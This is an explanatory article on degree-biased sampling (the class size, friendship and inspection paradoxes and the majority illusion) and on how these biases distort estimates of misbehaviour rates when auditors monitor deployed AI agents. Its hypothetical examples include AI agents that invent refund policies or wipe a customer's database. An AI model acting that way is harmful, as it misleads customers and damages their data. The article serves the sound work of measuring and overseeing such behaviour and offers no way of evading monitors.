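# Degree-biased sampling in audits of deployed AI systems

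## What an audit counts, and why some units are easier to reach

Degree-biased sampling produces a sample with too many well-connected members of a population, because the sampler finds members by following the connections between them. Statisticians and sociologists worked out the effect for college classes, friendships and prison terms long before anyone audited an AI system. It matters for these audits because auditors often have no complete list of the agents, users or conversations they are studying, and work from the ones they can reach through a platform, a customer or a log. The statistics are well established, but applying them to AI audits is mostly inference.

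Suppose an auditor inspects 1,000 conversations between customers and a company's AI agents, finds that the agent misstated the refund policy in 80 of them, and reports a rate of 8%. That rate describes the inspected conversations, but hardly anyone cares about those in particular. A reader may take it to mean that 8% of all the company's AI conversations go wrong, that 8% of its agents are faulty, or that 8% of its customers were told something false, and these three percentages can be very different.

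The *deployment* is all use of an AI system over a stated period, whether or not anyone can inspect it. The *monitor* is the person or program that inspects some of the interactions in the deployment. A *unit* is what the auditor counts, which can be a message, a conversation, a tool call (a request that the AI system sends to another program, such as a search engine), a user, an agent or a customer. *Prevalence* is the share of units of a stated kind that show the behaviour, so it has no definite meaning unless the auditor states the unit.

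Units also connect to one another, as when a user talks to an agent or an agent calls a tool. Each connection is a *link*, and the units and links together form a *network*. A unit's *degree* is the number of links it has. An agent's degree might be its number of conversations, users or tool calls, and the auditor has to choose which. An agent that has had a thousand conversations with a single user has a degree of a thousand if the auditor counts conversations, but only one if they count users. The *inclusion probability* is the chance that a given unit enters the sample. If the monitor drew agents uniformly at random from a full register, every agent would have the same inclusion probability. If the monitor finds agents through their conversations, an agent with many conversations has many more chances to be included.

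### Large classes and long runs

A college with two classes is enough to show the effect. One class has 10 students and the other has 90, so the mean class size is 50. If each of the 100 students is asked how large their class is, ten answer 10 and ninety answer 90, and the mean answer is (10 × 10 + 90 × 90) / 100 = 82. If the teachers are asked instead, their mean answer is 50, even though both groups answer truthfully.

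Feld and Grofman (1977), in *Variation in Class Size, the Class Size Paradox, and Some Consequences*, named the effect and measured it at the State University of New York at Stony Brook. The 737 classes taught there in spring 1974 had a mean size of 40.5, while the mean size that students experienced was 147. In the music department, an extreme case, the 30 courses had a mean size of 55, while the mean their students experienced was 659. Feld and Grofman also showed that the students' mean is the true mean multiplied by 1 + σ²/μ², where μ is the mean class size and σ² its variance. For the two-class college, that factor is 1 + 1,600/2,500 = 1.64, which again gives a students' mean of 1.64 × 50 = 82. The gap comes entirely from uneven class sizes, so if every class had 50 students, both means would be 50.

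Statisticians call the general pattern *size bias*. *Size Bias for One and All* (Arratia, Goldstein and Kochman, 2013) defines a size-biased draw as one that picks a unit of size x with probability x·f(x)/a, where f(x) is the share of units that have size x and a is the mean size. In a college with one class of 10 students and one of 90, half the classes are small, but a student picked at random is in the small class with probability 10 × 0.5 / 50, or 10%. "Size" can be any non-negative quantity, such as the number of students in a class, the minutes in a run or the number of links an agent has.

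When the size is a number of links, the result is the friendship paradox, which goes back to Feld's *Why Your Friends Have More Friends Than You Do* (1991). Someone with 40 friends appears in 40 people's circles of friends, while someone with one friend appears in only one. Lee and Jo's *Friendship paradoxes in networks* (2026) treats this and the class size paradox as cases of the *inspection paradox*, which occurs when an item's chance of selection is proportional to the quantity being studied. The observer need not belong to the groups being observed. Feld mentions an astronomical version, in which observers are more likely to notice galaxies with more planets, so the galaxies on record are larger on average than galaxies in general. A monitor of AI agents is in roughly the same position as the astronomer, observing from outside and more likely to notice larger units.

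Duration works the same way as class size. A passenger who walks up to a bus stop at an arbitrary moment is more likely to arrive in a long gap between buses than the number of long gaps would suggest, because long gaps take up more of the day. Arratia and colleagues, following the probabilist William Feller, explain that the passenger has picked an arbitrary instant, and that it is a mistake to treat this as picking an arbitrary gap. *The Waiting-Time Paradox* (2020) applies the same numbers to buses and friendships. Three of nine gaps between buses are long, yet the passenger will arrive in a long one more often than not. Similarly, three of nine students have 12 friends each, and a person who is friends with just one of the nine is likely to be friends with one of those three.

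Prison sentences show how large the distortion can get. In *Relay Races and Revolving Doors*, Downey used the sentences of people held in US federal prisons in June 2019 to estimate the sentences of everyone who passes through. The estimated mean was 3.6 years, compared with almost 13 years among the prisoners present on a given day. About 45% of all sentences were under a year, but a one-time visitor would find fewer than 5% of prisoners serving terms that short. Downey had to guess how sentences were spread within broad brackets, so the figures are rough, but the gap is far too wide to be a result of that guess.

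Watching for longer reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. An observer who stays for time y overlaps with a prisoner serving a sentence of length x with probability proportional to x + y, so x matters less as y grows. Downey estimates that during a 13-month stay, about 15% of the prisoners an observer meets are serving less than a year, which is still only a third of the true share.

An auditor who lists the AI agents running at noon takes a snapshot of this kind, and agents' working times vary enough for it to matter. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in the coding tool Claude Code (the stretch from when the model starts work to when it stops) lasted around 45 seconds, while in early January 2026 one turn in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes. A 45-minute turn is 60 times as likely as a 45-second turn to be under way at any given instant.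 If the monitor instead recorded every turn in progress during any part of a full hour, Downey's x + y rule would bring the ratio down to about 1.7. Both ratios are inferences from the published durations, and Anthropic did not sample turns in either way. A log of all the turns that began on a given day, each listed once, would avoid the problem.

### One set of records, several right answers

A random draw of conversations is still an excellent sample of conversations, but using it to describe something else is misleading.

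In a hypothetical deployment of 100 agents, 90 handle 10 conversations each and the other 10 handle 110 each, for 2,000 conversations in all. Five agents are faulty and misbehave in every conversation. If all five are busy agents, they account for 550 conversations, or 27.5% of the total. If all five are quiet agents, they account for 50, or 2.5%. In either case, a random sample of conversations will give a close estimate of the share of conversations with misbehavior. But 5% of the agents are faulty in both cases, so as an estimate of the share of faulty agents, the sample's figure will be much too high in the first case and too low in the second. An exact formula gives the size of this error.

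Counting each agent only once leaves the estimate too high. Suppose the auditor draws 100 of the 2,000 conversations and lists the agents behind them without repeats. A busy agent is almost certain to be on the list, while a quiet one has about a 40% chance. If the five faulty agents are among the busy ones, about 11% of the listed agents will be faulty. That is closer to the true rate than 27.5%, but still more than double it.

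Criminologists ran into the same difficulty with real records. Studies had suggested that half of the people released from US state prisons return within three to five years. Rhodes, Gaes and colleagues (2014), in *Following Incarceration, Most Released Offenders Never Return to Prison*, found that about two in three people who enter and leave prison never go back. Both findings can be right because the traditional method follows everyone released in a particular year, which overrepresents people who cycle in and out of prison, since they are released in many different years.

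Five years later, Rhodes, Gaes and colleagues (2019) compared the two counts for the same 16 states in *Event- and Offender-Based Recidivism Methodology Using the National Corrections Reporting Program*. Of the people released in 2000, 43% had not returned by 2014. Of all the distinct people who passed through prison between 2000 and 2014, an estimated 65% never returned. The difference comes from how the analyst weights the records. To illustrate, Rhodes and colleagues imagine five offenders at high risk of returning, who serve 19 prison terms in total, and five at low risk, who serve 5 in total. The high-risk offenders are half the people but account for nearly four-fifths of the terms. The yearly count suits an official who wants to know what risk this year's released prisoners pose, and the count of persons suits someone judging how the justice system performs over time. Rhodes and colleagues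 do not declare either count the correct one, but they warn against substituting one for the other.

An AI auditor faces much the same choice, with agents in place of prisoners and conversations in place of releases. To find out how often customers hear a false refund policy, the auditor should count conversations, which gives busy agents more weight because more customers hear what they say. If the operator wants to know how many agents need repair, the auditor should count each agent once, however busy it is.

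The quantity in the first of these cases goes by the name of *exposure*: how much of what people actually encounter shows the behaviour. It is often the more important of the two. Feld gives the example of a highway that stands empty for most of the day: the average over all hours is little comfort when the majority of drivers use it at rush hour. Social media companies have built the same thought into their statistics. Meta's *Prevalence* defines the prevalence of violating content on Facebook and Instagram as a share of views, so that 0.20% means 20 of every 10,000 views, on the grounds that people may see a single post a million times or not at all. Pinterest does likewise. The daily measure that Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe is

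θ = Σ CⱼYⱼ / Σ Cⱼ,

where Cⱼ is the number of views that item j received that day and Yⱼ is 1 if the item breaks the policy and 0 if it does not. Replace every Cⱼ with 1 and the formula gives the share of items instead. Exposure is therefore a prevalence as well, with the view as its unit, and it misleads only a reader who takes it for a share of posts.

For fake accounts, Meta instead reports a share of monthly active accounts, on the assumption that harm grows with the number of fake accounts even if people never come across them. Its view-based measure is based on the assumption that harm grows in proportion to views. Either may be reasonable for a social network, but an AI auditor should consider whether the assumption fits before adopting the measure. If an agent wipes a customer's database once in ten thousand conversations, the share of conversations affected is tiny, and the share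 of agents may be too, but neither gives much idea of the damage.

Counting agents or users, unlike counting conversations, also requires deciding how many bad interactions make an agent bad or put a user in the affected group. That decision can change the estimate a good deal. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Presumably a few messages are enough to include a user in the count, while most of that user's messages that week show no such signs.

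"Bias" here means a mismatch between a sample and the quantity that someone claims to have measured with it, so the same 1,000 conversations can be unbiased for one claim and badly biased for another. The auditor who found 80 misstatements can defend 8% as a rate per conversation if every conversation in the deployment had the same chance of inspection. To estimate a rate per agent, the auditor would also need to know at least how many conversations each sampled agent had.

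## How following links changes the measured rate

In the hypothetical deployment of 100 agents, the same five faulty agents made up 27.5% or 2.5% of a sample, depending on how busy they were. The general size of this error can be calculated for *link-based sampling*, in which a monitor picks one link at random from all the links in a network and inspects the unit at one end. A unit with 50 links is at the end of 50 of them, so the monitor is 25 times as likely to inspect it as a unit with 2 links.

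### The mean degree at the end of a link

Write kᵢ for the degree of unit i and n for the number of units. The sum of all the degrees, Σkᵢ, is the number of link ends in the network, and kᵢ of those ends belong to unit i. The chance that a random link end leads to unit i is therefore kᵢ / Σkᵢ. Multiply each unit's degree by that chance, add up, and the mean degree of the units that the monitor reaches is

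Σkᵢ² / Σkᵢ.

Dividing top and bottom by n turns this into the mean of the squared degrees over the mean degree, μ. The variance σ² is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, so the mean of the squares is μ² + σ², and

mean degree at the end of a random link = (μ² + σ²) / μ = μ + σ²/μ.

This is the class-size result again, since μ(1 + σ²/μ²) = μ + σ²/μ. Feld tried it on eight girls at one high school, who had 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4 friends. Their mean is 2.5 and the variance is 1.25, so the mean at the end of a random friendship should be 2.5 + 1.25/2.5 = 3. A direct count gives the same answer. The girls have 20 friends in total, counting each girl once for every friend she has, and those 20 friends have 60 friends, or 3 each on average.

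As with class sizes, the gap comes entirely from unevenness in how many links each person has, and it can be large. Lee and Jo report that the 721 million people active on Facebook in May 2011 had an average of 190 friends, while people reached by following a random friendship had an average of 635. By the formula, the standard deviation must have been about 290 friends, or about 1.5 times the mean.

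### From degree to behaviour

A monitor might record more than the degree of the units it reaches. Eom and Jo (2014), in *Generalized friendship paradox in complex networks*, replaced degree with an arbitrary characteristic and named the result the *generalised friendship paradox*. For example, a scientist's coauthors have, on average, more publications and citations than the scientist does, as well as more coauthors.

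Let xᵢ be the characteristic of unit i. In an audit it might be 1 if an agent shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not, in which case the plain average of the xᵢ is the true prevalence. Link-based sampling gives Σkᵢxᵢ / Σkᵢ instead, or, after dividing top and bottom by n, the mean of the products kᵢxᵢ over μ. The mean of a product differs from the product of the means by the covariance, and the covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. So

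sampled rate = true rate + ρσₖσₓ / μ,

where ρ is the *degree–behaviour correlation*, σₖ is the standard deviation of the degrees and σₓ is that of the behaviour. The standard deviations and the mean degree are all positive, which leaves ρ alone to settle the direction of the error. If well-connected units show the behaviour more often, the sample overstates it. If they show it less often, the sample understates it. If ρ is zero, the sampled rate is right on average, however uneven the degrees are.

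For a yes-or-no behaviour there is a simpler version. Let p be the true prevalence and μ₁ the mean degree of the units that show the behaviour. There are np such units, and between them they have npμ₁ of the network's nμ link ends, so the sampled rate is pμ₁/μ. The *overstatement factor*, which is the sampled rate divided by the true one, is then just

μ₁ / μ.

If misbehaving agents have, on average, three times as many links as agents overall, a link-based sample overstates their prevalence threefold. Their average can't be higher than the most links any agent has, or lower than the fewest. An auditor who knows only the highest, lowest and mean number of links per agent can therefore work out the largest possible error in each direction.

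### A thousand agents

In a hypothetical population of 1,000 agents, 100 have 50 links each and 900 have 2 each. If each link is a conversation with a user, there are 5,000 + 1,800 = 6,800 conversations, and the mean degree is 6.8. If 30 of the agents with 50 links and 9 of those with 2 links sometimes invent a refund policy, the true prevalence is 39 in 1,000, or 3.9%.

Those 39 agents account for 30 × 50 + 9 × 2 = 1,518 conversations. A monitor that draws conversations at random and checks the agent behind each one will find a faulty agent in 1,518 / 6,800 = 22.3% of its draws. This matches the short formula, which gives an overstatement factor of 38.9 / 6.8 = 5.7, where 38.9 is the mean degree of the faulty agents. It also matches the long formula, which gives 0.039 + 0.449 × 14.4 × 0.1936 / 6.8 = 0.223, where 0.449 is the correlation and 14.4 and 0.1936 are the standard deviations.

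If all 39 faulty agents are quiet instead, they account for only 78 conversations, and the same monitor reports about 1.1%. The number of faulty agents, the total number of conversations and the sampling method have not changed.

| Faulty busy agents | Faulty quiet agents | Correlation | Sampled rate | Overstatement factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 0 | 0.60 | 28.7% | 7.4 |
| 30 | 9 | 0.45 | 22.3% | 5.7 |
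| 4 | 35 | 0.00 | 4.0% | 1.0 |
| 0 | 39 | −0.07 | 1.1% | 0.29 |

The bottom row deserves a second look, because most people would dismiss a correlation of −0.07 as noise, and here it goes with an estimate less than a third of the truth. Dividing the long formula by the true rate shows why:

overstatement factor = 1 + ρ × (σₖ/μ) × √((1 − p)/p).

The error, as a fraction of the true rate, is the correlation multiplied by the relative spread of the degrees and by a term that grows as the behaviour gets rarer. In this network the product of the last two is about 10.5, so a correlation of 0.01 in either direction shifts the estimate by about a tenth of the true rate. Auditors often look for rare behaviour in deployments where some agents are far busier than others. A correlation coefficient is then a poor guide to the size of the error, and the ratio of mean degrees is much easier to interpret.

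Real networks show the same thing. Eom and Jo linked 242,592 authors in the *Physical Review* journals to their coauthors. The average author had 10.2 publications, but authors reached by following a random link averaged 102.1. The correlation between numbers of coauthors and publications was 0.79. An author's average number of citations per paper was almost uncorrelated with the number of coauthors (0.07), yet the link-based average was 12.4 citations, 59% above the true average of 7.8. In a smaller network built from Google Scholar profiles, the correlation between coauthors and total citations was about six times as strong, at 0.44, but the overstatement was only a little larger, at 75%. Much of the reason is that the number of coauthors varied more in the *Physical Review* network, where the published averages imply a standard deviation of 3.5 times the mean, compared with about 1.2 times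 in the Google Scholar network.

### The error can go either way

In the friendship paradox, following links leads on average to nodes of higher degree. Whether it also leads to higher values of another characteristic depends on how that characteristic correlates with degree. When the correlation is negative, following links leads to lower values on average. Eom and Jo call this an "anti-GFP" and mention proteins as a possible source of examples. Proteins that interact with many others tend to evolve more slowly, so a biologist who reached proteins by following their interactions would underestimate how fast proteins evolve in general.

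Following links can overstate one behaviour and understate another in the same population. Lee and Jo describe a study by Luceri and colleagues of Twitter users during the 2020 US election and the COVID-19 pandemic. Link-based averages overstated how readily users passed on web links that their neighbours had already posted, and understated how many web links users shared without first seeing them from a neighbour.

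For AI agents, the correlation between degree and misbehaviour could plausibly be positive or negative. Busy agents may meet more of the strange or hostile users who provoke misbehaviour, which would make it positive. But an operator presumably tests and repairs its busiest agents first, so the remaining faults may be concentrated in agents that hardly anyone uses. Both explanations are guesses, and an auditor who presents a link-based rate as a cautious upper limit is relying on the first. The auditor should have some evidence about the degrees of the agents that misbehave before presenting the rate that way.

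### Starting from a unit instead of a link

A monitor can also draw a unit at random and then inspect one of its neighbours, again at random. An auditor does roughly this when they pick customers from a list and look at one of the agents each customer has used. This method, *neighbour-based sampling*, has different inclusion probabilities from link-based sampling.

Every unit has the same chance, 1/n, of being the starting point, and that chance is split equally among its neighbours, so each neighbour of a unit with ten links gets a tenth of it. The chance that a single draw ends at unit i is therefore κᵢ/n, where κᵢ is the sum of 1/kⱼ over all of i's neighbours j. A unit is more likely to be drawn if it has many neighbours and those neighbours have few other links. In the customer example, an agent whose 50 customers use no other agent has a κᵢ of 50. If those customers each used ten agents,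 its κᵢ would be only 5, although its degree would be the same.

Cantwell, Kirkley and Newman (2020), in *The friendship paradox in real and model networks*, worked out the resulting error. The average of the κᵢ is exactly 1, because each of the n starting units gives out one full share. It follows that

neighbour-based rate = true rate + covariance of xᵢ and κᵢ.

Degree doesn't appear in this formula except through κ.

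A star network shows the difference between link-based and neighbour-based sampling. One hub links to nine leaves, the leaves have no other links, and only the hub shows the behaviour, so the true prevalence is 10%. Link-based sampling gives 50%, because nine of the 18 link ends belong to the hub. Neighbour-based sampling gives 90%, because the monitor starts at a leaf nine times out of ten and a leaf's only neighbour is the hub. Feld used the same star to compare degrees. The mean is 1.8 links for all units, 5 for the unit at the end of a random link, and 8.2 for a random neighbour of a random unit. He conjectured that the star is the extreme case, with a neighbour-based error in mean degree twice the link-based one.

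Neighbour-based sampling may produce no error at all. Feld imagined 16 people, four with three friends each and twelve with one friend each. The link-based mean is 2.0 friends however the friendships are arranged. If the four popular people are friends only with one another and the other twelve pair off, the neighbour-based mean is 1.5, which is the true mean. If each popular person is instead friends with three of the twelve, who have no other friends, the neighbour-based mean is 2.5.

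Suppose that, in the same arrangements, only the four popular people show a behaviour, so its true prevalence is 25%. Link-based sampling gives 50% in every arrangement. Neighbour-based sampling gives 25% when the four are linked only to each other and 75% when each is at the centre of a small star. Knowing each person's degree and whether they show the behaviour is enough to predict the link-based error, but the neighbour-based error also depends on who is linked to whom.

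Lee (2026) compares the two kinds of mean in real networks in *Friendship-paradox paradox*. In a karate club with 34 members, the true mean degree is 4.6, the link-based mean is 7.8 and the neighbour-based mean is 9.6. The club somewhat resembles a star, because members with few ties tend to have well-connected neighbours. Among 115 American college football teams, the same three means are 10.66, 10.73 and 10.72. The teams have nearly equal numbers of links, so neither kind of sampling changes the mean much.

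These results are about averages and don't imply that most units have fewer links than their neighbours. Lee found that only 43% of teams in the football network have a lower degree than the mean of their neighbours. The majority illusion is a separate effect that concerns what an individual monitor observes from its own position.

### When the two errors have opposite signs

In the star, both methods overstate the behaviour. If they always erred in the same direction, an auditor could use the degree–behaviour correlation to predict the sign of the error without knowing the whole network. Cantwell and colleagues give some reason to expect the errors to agree in direction. They prove that degree and κ are never negatively correlated, and they expect that in practice a characteristic associated with high degree will also be associated with high κ, though they note that this is not mathematically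 guaranteed.

Sampling a random link and sampling a random agent's neighbour can bias the measured rate in opposite directions. Suppose that in a deployment of 100 agents, two coordinating agents are each linked only to the same ten workers. The workers have no other links, and the remaining 88 agents form 44 isolated pairs. Only the ten workers show the behaviour, so the true prevalence is 10%. Each worker has two links, against a mean of 1.28 across all agents, so picking a random link and then one of the two agents it joins overstates the prevalence, at 15.6%. But a monitor that starts from a random agent and moves to a random neighbour reaches a worker only if it starts at one of the two coordinators, so it measures a rate of 2% on average.

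Evtushenko and Kleinberg (2021) proved in *Node-based Generalized Friendship Paradox fails* that neighbour-based sampling can understate the average of a characteristic even when its correlation with degree is arbitrarily close to 1. They start with an eight-unit network in which this happens, then keep adding units whose characteristic equals both their own degree and the average characteristic of their neighbours. The new units add nothing to the total error, so it stays negative, but the correlation rises towards 1 as their number grows. The error per unit shrinks as this network grows, though Evtushenko and Kleinberg say that a more elaborate construction avoids that.

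Evtushenko and Kleinberg show, however, that in any one finite network the neighbour-based error can't be negative once the correlation passes some level below 1. In certain networks, including stars, the two errors always have the same sign. This happens when κ is an exact linear function of degree, which is unlikely in a network with any complexity. Two of the 100,000 random ten-unit networks they generated met this condition.

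It is less clear how often this happens with real characteristics. The two researchers examined the Facebook networks of 100 American institutions, which averaged about 12,800 users each. The characteristic they used was the share of a user's friends who reported the same gender as the user. In nine of the networks, this share rose with degree, but the neighbour-based average was below the true one. They also searched for the most troublesome characteristic they could assign to each network, and found cases where the correlation with degree and the error in the neighbour-based average had opposite signs, at correlations of up to 0.45.

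Alipourfard and colleagues (2019), in *Friendship Paradox Biases Perceptions in Directed Networks*, made a similar comparison using a yes-or-no characteristic, whether a Twitter user had used a given hashtag. The optimistic expectation held for more than nine in ten of the 1,153 popular hashtags. For the other 94, the link-based and neighbour-based errors had opposite signs, but both were close to zero. These results are weaker evidence about AI agents than about Twitter hashtags, because a deployment in which a few coordinators pass work to many identical workers may look much more like the 100-agent example than like a social network.

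### Which links to count

A call from one AI agent to another is a directed link, like a follow on Twitter. Lee and Jo show that the link-based formula still holds for directed links if the degree in it counts only links in the relevant direction. A monitor that picks a random call and inspects the agent that received it selects agents in proportion to the calls they receive, so it will never sample an agent that makes a thousand calls but receives none.

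The direction of links also affects neighbour-based sampling. For a hashtag to look more popular to the average user than it is, the people using it must have many followers, and *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* (2024) adds that those followers must follow few other people. This second condition is another effect of κ, since a follower who follows only three accounts gives each of them a third of a share. When both conditions hold, according to the paper, a topic can appear up to four times as popular as it is.

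Links can also repeat, as when one customer has 40 conversations with the same agent. In *A comprehensive generalization of the Friendship Paradox to weights and attributes*, Evtushenko and Kleinberg (2024) extended both kinds of sampling to weighted links, where the weight can be the number of interactions. The link-based formula still holds if the total weight of a unit's links replaces its degree. An auditor who samples conversations should therefore use each agent's number of conversations as its degree, while one who samples from a list of customer–agent pairs without repeats should use each agent's number of customers.

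When they assigned characteristics to units at random, the sampled average fell below the true one about half the time. This suggests what to expect when links and behaviour are unrelated.

### Correlation from activity alone

In an audit of AI agents, those with more interactions will often be more likely to be counted as faulty, even if no agent is worse than any other, because they have had more opportunities to misbehave. Suppose every agent misbehaves in 0.1% of its interactions, independently each time, and the auditor counts an agent as faulty if it has ever misbehaved. The chance that an agent with k interactions is counted as faulty is then 1 − 0.999ᵏ, which is about 1% for 10 interactions, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000.

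Consider a hypothetical deployment in which 900 agents have 10 interactions each, 100 agents have 1,000 each, and the fault rate per interaction is 0.1% throughout. About 7.2% of agents would be faulty by this definition. A monitor that draws interactions at random and looks through the full history of the agent behind each one would find a faulty agent in about 58% of its draws, overstating the share of faulty agents by a factor of eight. The 7.2% is correct for "agents that have ever done it", but it depends heavily on the length of the audit and will approach 100% if the same agents run for long enough.

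A monitor that checks only the interaction it has drawn, not the agent's history, will find misbehaviour in 0.1% of its draws. This rate underestimates the share of agents that have ever misbehaved by a factor of about 70.

Changing the definition of a faulty agent can turn an overstatement into an understatement, even if the agents behave exactly as before. Suppose the auditor decides that a single lapse is too harsh a test, and counts an agent as faulty only if it misbehaved in at least 5% of its interactions. An agent with 10 interactions still needs only one lapse, which has a 1% chance of happening. An agent with 1,000 interactions would need 50 lapses when it can expect one, which practically never happens. The faulty agents are therefore all agents with few interactions that lapsed by chance. They make up about 0.9% of the agents, but the monitor that draws interactions and checks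 histories finds them in only 0.08% of its draws, an understatement by a factor of eleven.

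## What a single monitor sees: the majority illusion

Link-based and neighbour-based rates are averages over all the draws that a monitor could make. In practice, a monitor often sits on one platform or tool and inspects only the agents linked to it. It measures the share of its own neighbours that show the behaviour, which can be far from either average. In the star network where only the hub shows the behaviour, a monitor at any of the nine leaves measures a rate of 100%, and a monitor at the hub measures 0%. The neighbour-based rate is the mean of those ten figures, 90%, which a monitor would not measure from any position in the network.

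*The "Majority Illusion" in Social Networks* (Lerman, Yan and Wu, 2016) coined the term *majority illusion* for cases where many observers see a behaviour in most of their neighbours although it is rare overall. Its example is a network of 14 nodes, three of which are "active", meaning they show the behaviour. With one choice of the three, at least half of every inactive node's neighbours are active. With another choice, this is true of no inactive node, although the prevalence is 21% in both cases.

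"At least half" is a looser test than a majority, since a node with one active neighbour out of two passes it. *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* uses the same looser test for the karate club, where eight of the 34 members hold a trait and all but two of the others see it in at least half of their friends. A strict majority is also possible, even for every observer at once. In *What Makes Majority Illusion Easy to Detect?*, Schierreich and Schlotter (2026) draw a network of four red and six blue agents in which each agent has more red neighbours than blue ones. The red agents are all linked to one another, and each blue agent's only neighbour is red.

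### From one neighbour to a majority

Lerman and colleagues built a model that predicts how many observers will see an active majority. Its inputs are how often units of each degree show the behaviour and how often units of one degree link to units of another.

Take an observer with k neighbours. Let p(k) be the share of units that have degree k, and q(k) = kp(k)/μ the chance that a random link end belongs to such a unit. Let e(k, k′) be the chance that a random link has a unit of degree k at one end and a unit of degree k′ at the other. Then each of the observer's neighbours has degree k′ with probability e(k, k′)/q(k). Multiplying by the share of degree-k′ units that are active, and adding up over all k′, gives the chance that a given neighbour is active:

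a(k) = Σ P(active | k′) × e(k, k′) / q(k).

The model then treats the k neighbours as k independent tosses of a coin that comes up active with probability a(k). The chance that more than half of them are active is a binomial sum over every n greater than k/2:

M(k) = Σ (k choose n) × a(k)ⁿ × (1 − a(k))ᵏ⁻ⁿ.

Averaging M(k) with weights p(k) gives the predicted share of units that see an active majority. Any other threshold can replace one half. For example, an auditor may care more about how many monitors would see a rate above 10% than how many would see a majority.

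The share of agents that see a faulty majority depends on who links to whom. In the earlier population of 1,000 agents, 100 busy agents have 50 links each and 900 quiet ones have 2 each. Suppose the links are calls between agents and all 39 faulty agents are busy. The true prevalence is 3.9%, but if the links form at random, any neighbour has a 28.7% chance of being faulty, which is the link-based rate. A quiet agent sees a faulty majority only if both its neighbours are faulty, which has a probability of 0.287², or 8.2%. A busy agent would need at least 26 faulty neighbours out of 50, which almost never happens. About 7.4% of all agents therefore see a faulty majority.

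If the quiet agents are linked only to busy ones, 39% of their neighbours are faulty, and the share of agents that see a faulty majority rises to 13.7%. If the quiet agents are linked only to each other, none of them has a faulty neighbour, and the share falls below 1%. The degrees and the faulty agents are the same in all three cases.

The share of observers that see an active majority must be less than twice the neighbour-based rate, because each of them contributes more than one half to the neighbour-based average. Most observers can therefore be under the illusion only if the neighbour-based rate is above 25%. If 1% of agents are faulty, the neighbour-based rate would have to overstate the true rate by a factor of more than 25.

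### Simulated networks and borrowed ones

To see how strong the illusion could get, Lerman and colleagues simulated networks of 10,000 nodes, 5% of them active. The degrees followed a power law, with the share of nodes of degree k proportional to k^−α. A smaller α makes the degrees more uneven. They rewired pairs of links to change which nodes were neighbours without changing any node's degree, and swapped the active label between nodes to change the degree–behaviour correlation. With α at 2.1, the most uneven setting, 60–80% of nodes could see a majority of their neighbours active.

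In Lee and Jo's example settings for that figure, the degree–behaviour correlation was about 0.4 and the correlation between the degrees of linked nodes was −0.35, which means that hubs were linked mainly to low-degree nodes. By the upper limit above, the neighbour-based rate in those networks must have been over 30%, at least six times the true rate.

The effect was stronger when degrees were more uneven, when degree and behaviour were more highly correlated, and when hubs tended more to link to low-degree nodes. The last condition matters because a hub makes up half of what an observer with two neighbours sees, but only a fiftieth of what another hub with 50 neighbours sees. The illusion was much weaker in random networks whose nodes had fairly similar degrees, but it still appeared, especially when 20% of the nodes were active.

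Lerman and colleagues then studied six real networks, ranging in size from 1,490 political blogs to 36,692 addresses in the emails of the energy company Enron. The other four consisted of physicists who had coauthored papers, interacting human proteins, Twitter users, and users of the news-sharing site Digg. With 20% of nodes active and a high enough correlation, 60–70% of the nodes in the blog, Twitter and Enron networks had mostly active neighbors. The effect was smaller in the physicist and protein networks, where hubs tend to link to other hubs.

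The links in these networks were real, but Lerman and colleagues assigned the active label themselves and swapped it towards the hubs until the correlation was as high as they wanted. The experiment shows that a strong illusion is possible in real networks, but not that any real behaviour is distributed in a way that produces one.

The model also simplifies by treating an observer's neighbours as independent coin tosses, when they may resemble each other. *The Transsortative Structure of Networks* (2019) examines networks in which nodes that share a neighbour have similar degrees. If the behaviour correlates with degree, those nodes also tend to behave alike, which strengthens the illusion. Suppose an observer has 11 neighbours, each faulty with probability 0.3. The observer has an 8% chance of seeing a faulty majority if the neighbours are independent, and a 30% chance if they are always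 all faulty or all sound. AI agents that run on the same underlying model could easily be closer to the second case, although that is a guess.

### When the illusion should not appear

If the behaviour is unrelated to position in the network, it is very unlikely that most members of a large network will see the wrong majority. Venema-Los, Christoff and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Majority Illusions in Large Random Networks* for nodes that are each independently coloured red with the same probability p, and blue otherwise, where p is not one half. As the network grows, the chance that more than half of the nodes see the wrong majority tends to zero. The result holds for every sequence of networks that "converges locally", which roughly means that the surroundings of a typical node settle into a stable pattern as the network grows.

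The proof has two parts. First, if red is the rarer colour, the chance that a node sees a red majority is below one half by a fixed margin, whatever the node's degree. Second, most pairs of nodes in such a network have no neighbours in common, so what they see is independent, and the share of deceived nodes stays close to its average. A large star is an exception because nearly every node sees only the hub, so if the hub has the rarer colour, almost every node is deceived.

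This theorem rules out an illusion for most observers, but some will still be badly wrong. If 5% of agents are faulty at random, a monitor that can see only one agent has a 5% chance of measuring a fault rate of 100%.

The outcome can be very different when colour depends on degree. In random networks where every pair of nodes is equally likely to be linked, Venema-Los and colleagues found that the probability of a widespread illusion still tends to zero, even though better-connected nodes were more likely to be red. They then considered a model where nodes have positions in space and very unequal weights, and are more likely to link if they are close together or heavy. When every node with more than ten links is red, the probability of a widespread illusion tends to one, although their calculation implies that at most about 21% of nodes are red. They chose the parameters to keep the proof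 simple, and the resulting degrees are slightly more uneven than those in the most uneven networks Lerman and colleagues simulated. The result proves that the illusion can be near certain, but it is little evidence of how common the illusion is.

Venema-Los and colleagues point out that most nodes can be under the illusion even when all nodes have the same degree. The neighbour-based rate then equals the true rate, so by the earlier limit, more than 25% of nodes must have the behaviour. If the behaviour is rarer, most nodes can be under the illusion only if degrees are uneven.

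An auditor also cannot expect to rule out the illusion by studying the links alone. Schierreich and Schlotter report that deciding whether a network allows some labelling that deceives a given share of its members is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all networks. They give fast methods for some special kinds, including networks in which a few "super-stars" connect many small communities. If the auditor already knows which agents are faulty, checking for the illusion only requires counting.

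### Neighbours that resemble each other

A monitor's position can also make a behaviour look rarer than it is. Linked people tend to be similar, which sociologists call *homophily*. In *Homophily and minority size explain perception biases in social networks*, Lee, Karimi and colleagues (2017) studied how this affects people's estimates of how common a minority trait is. When people with the trait mostly know each other, they overestimate its prevalence and everyone else underestimates it. When links run mainly between unlike people, the errors reverse.

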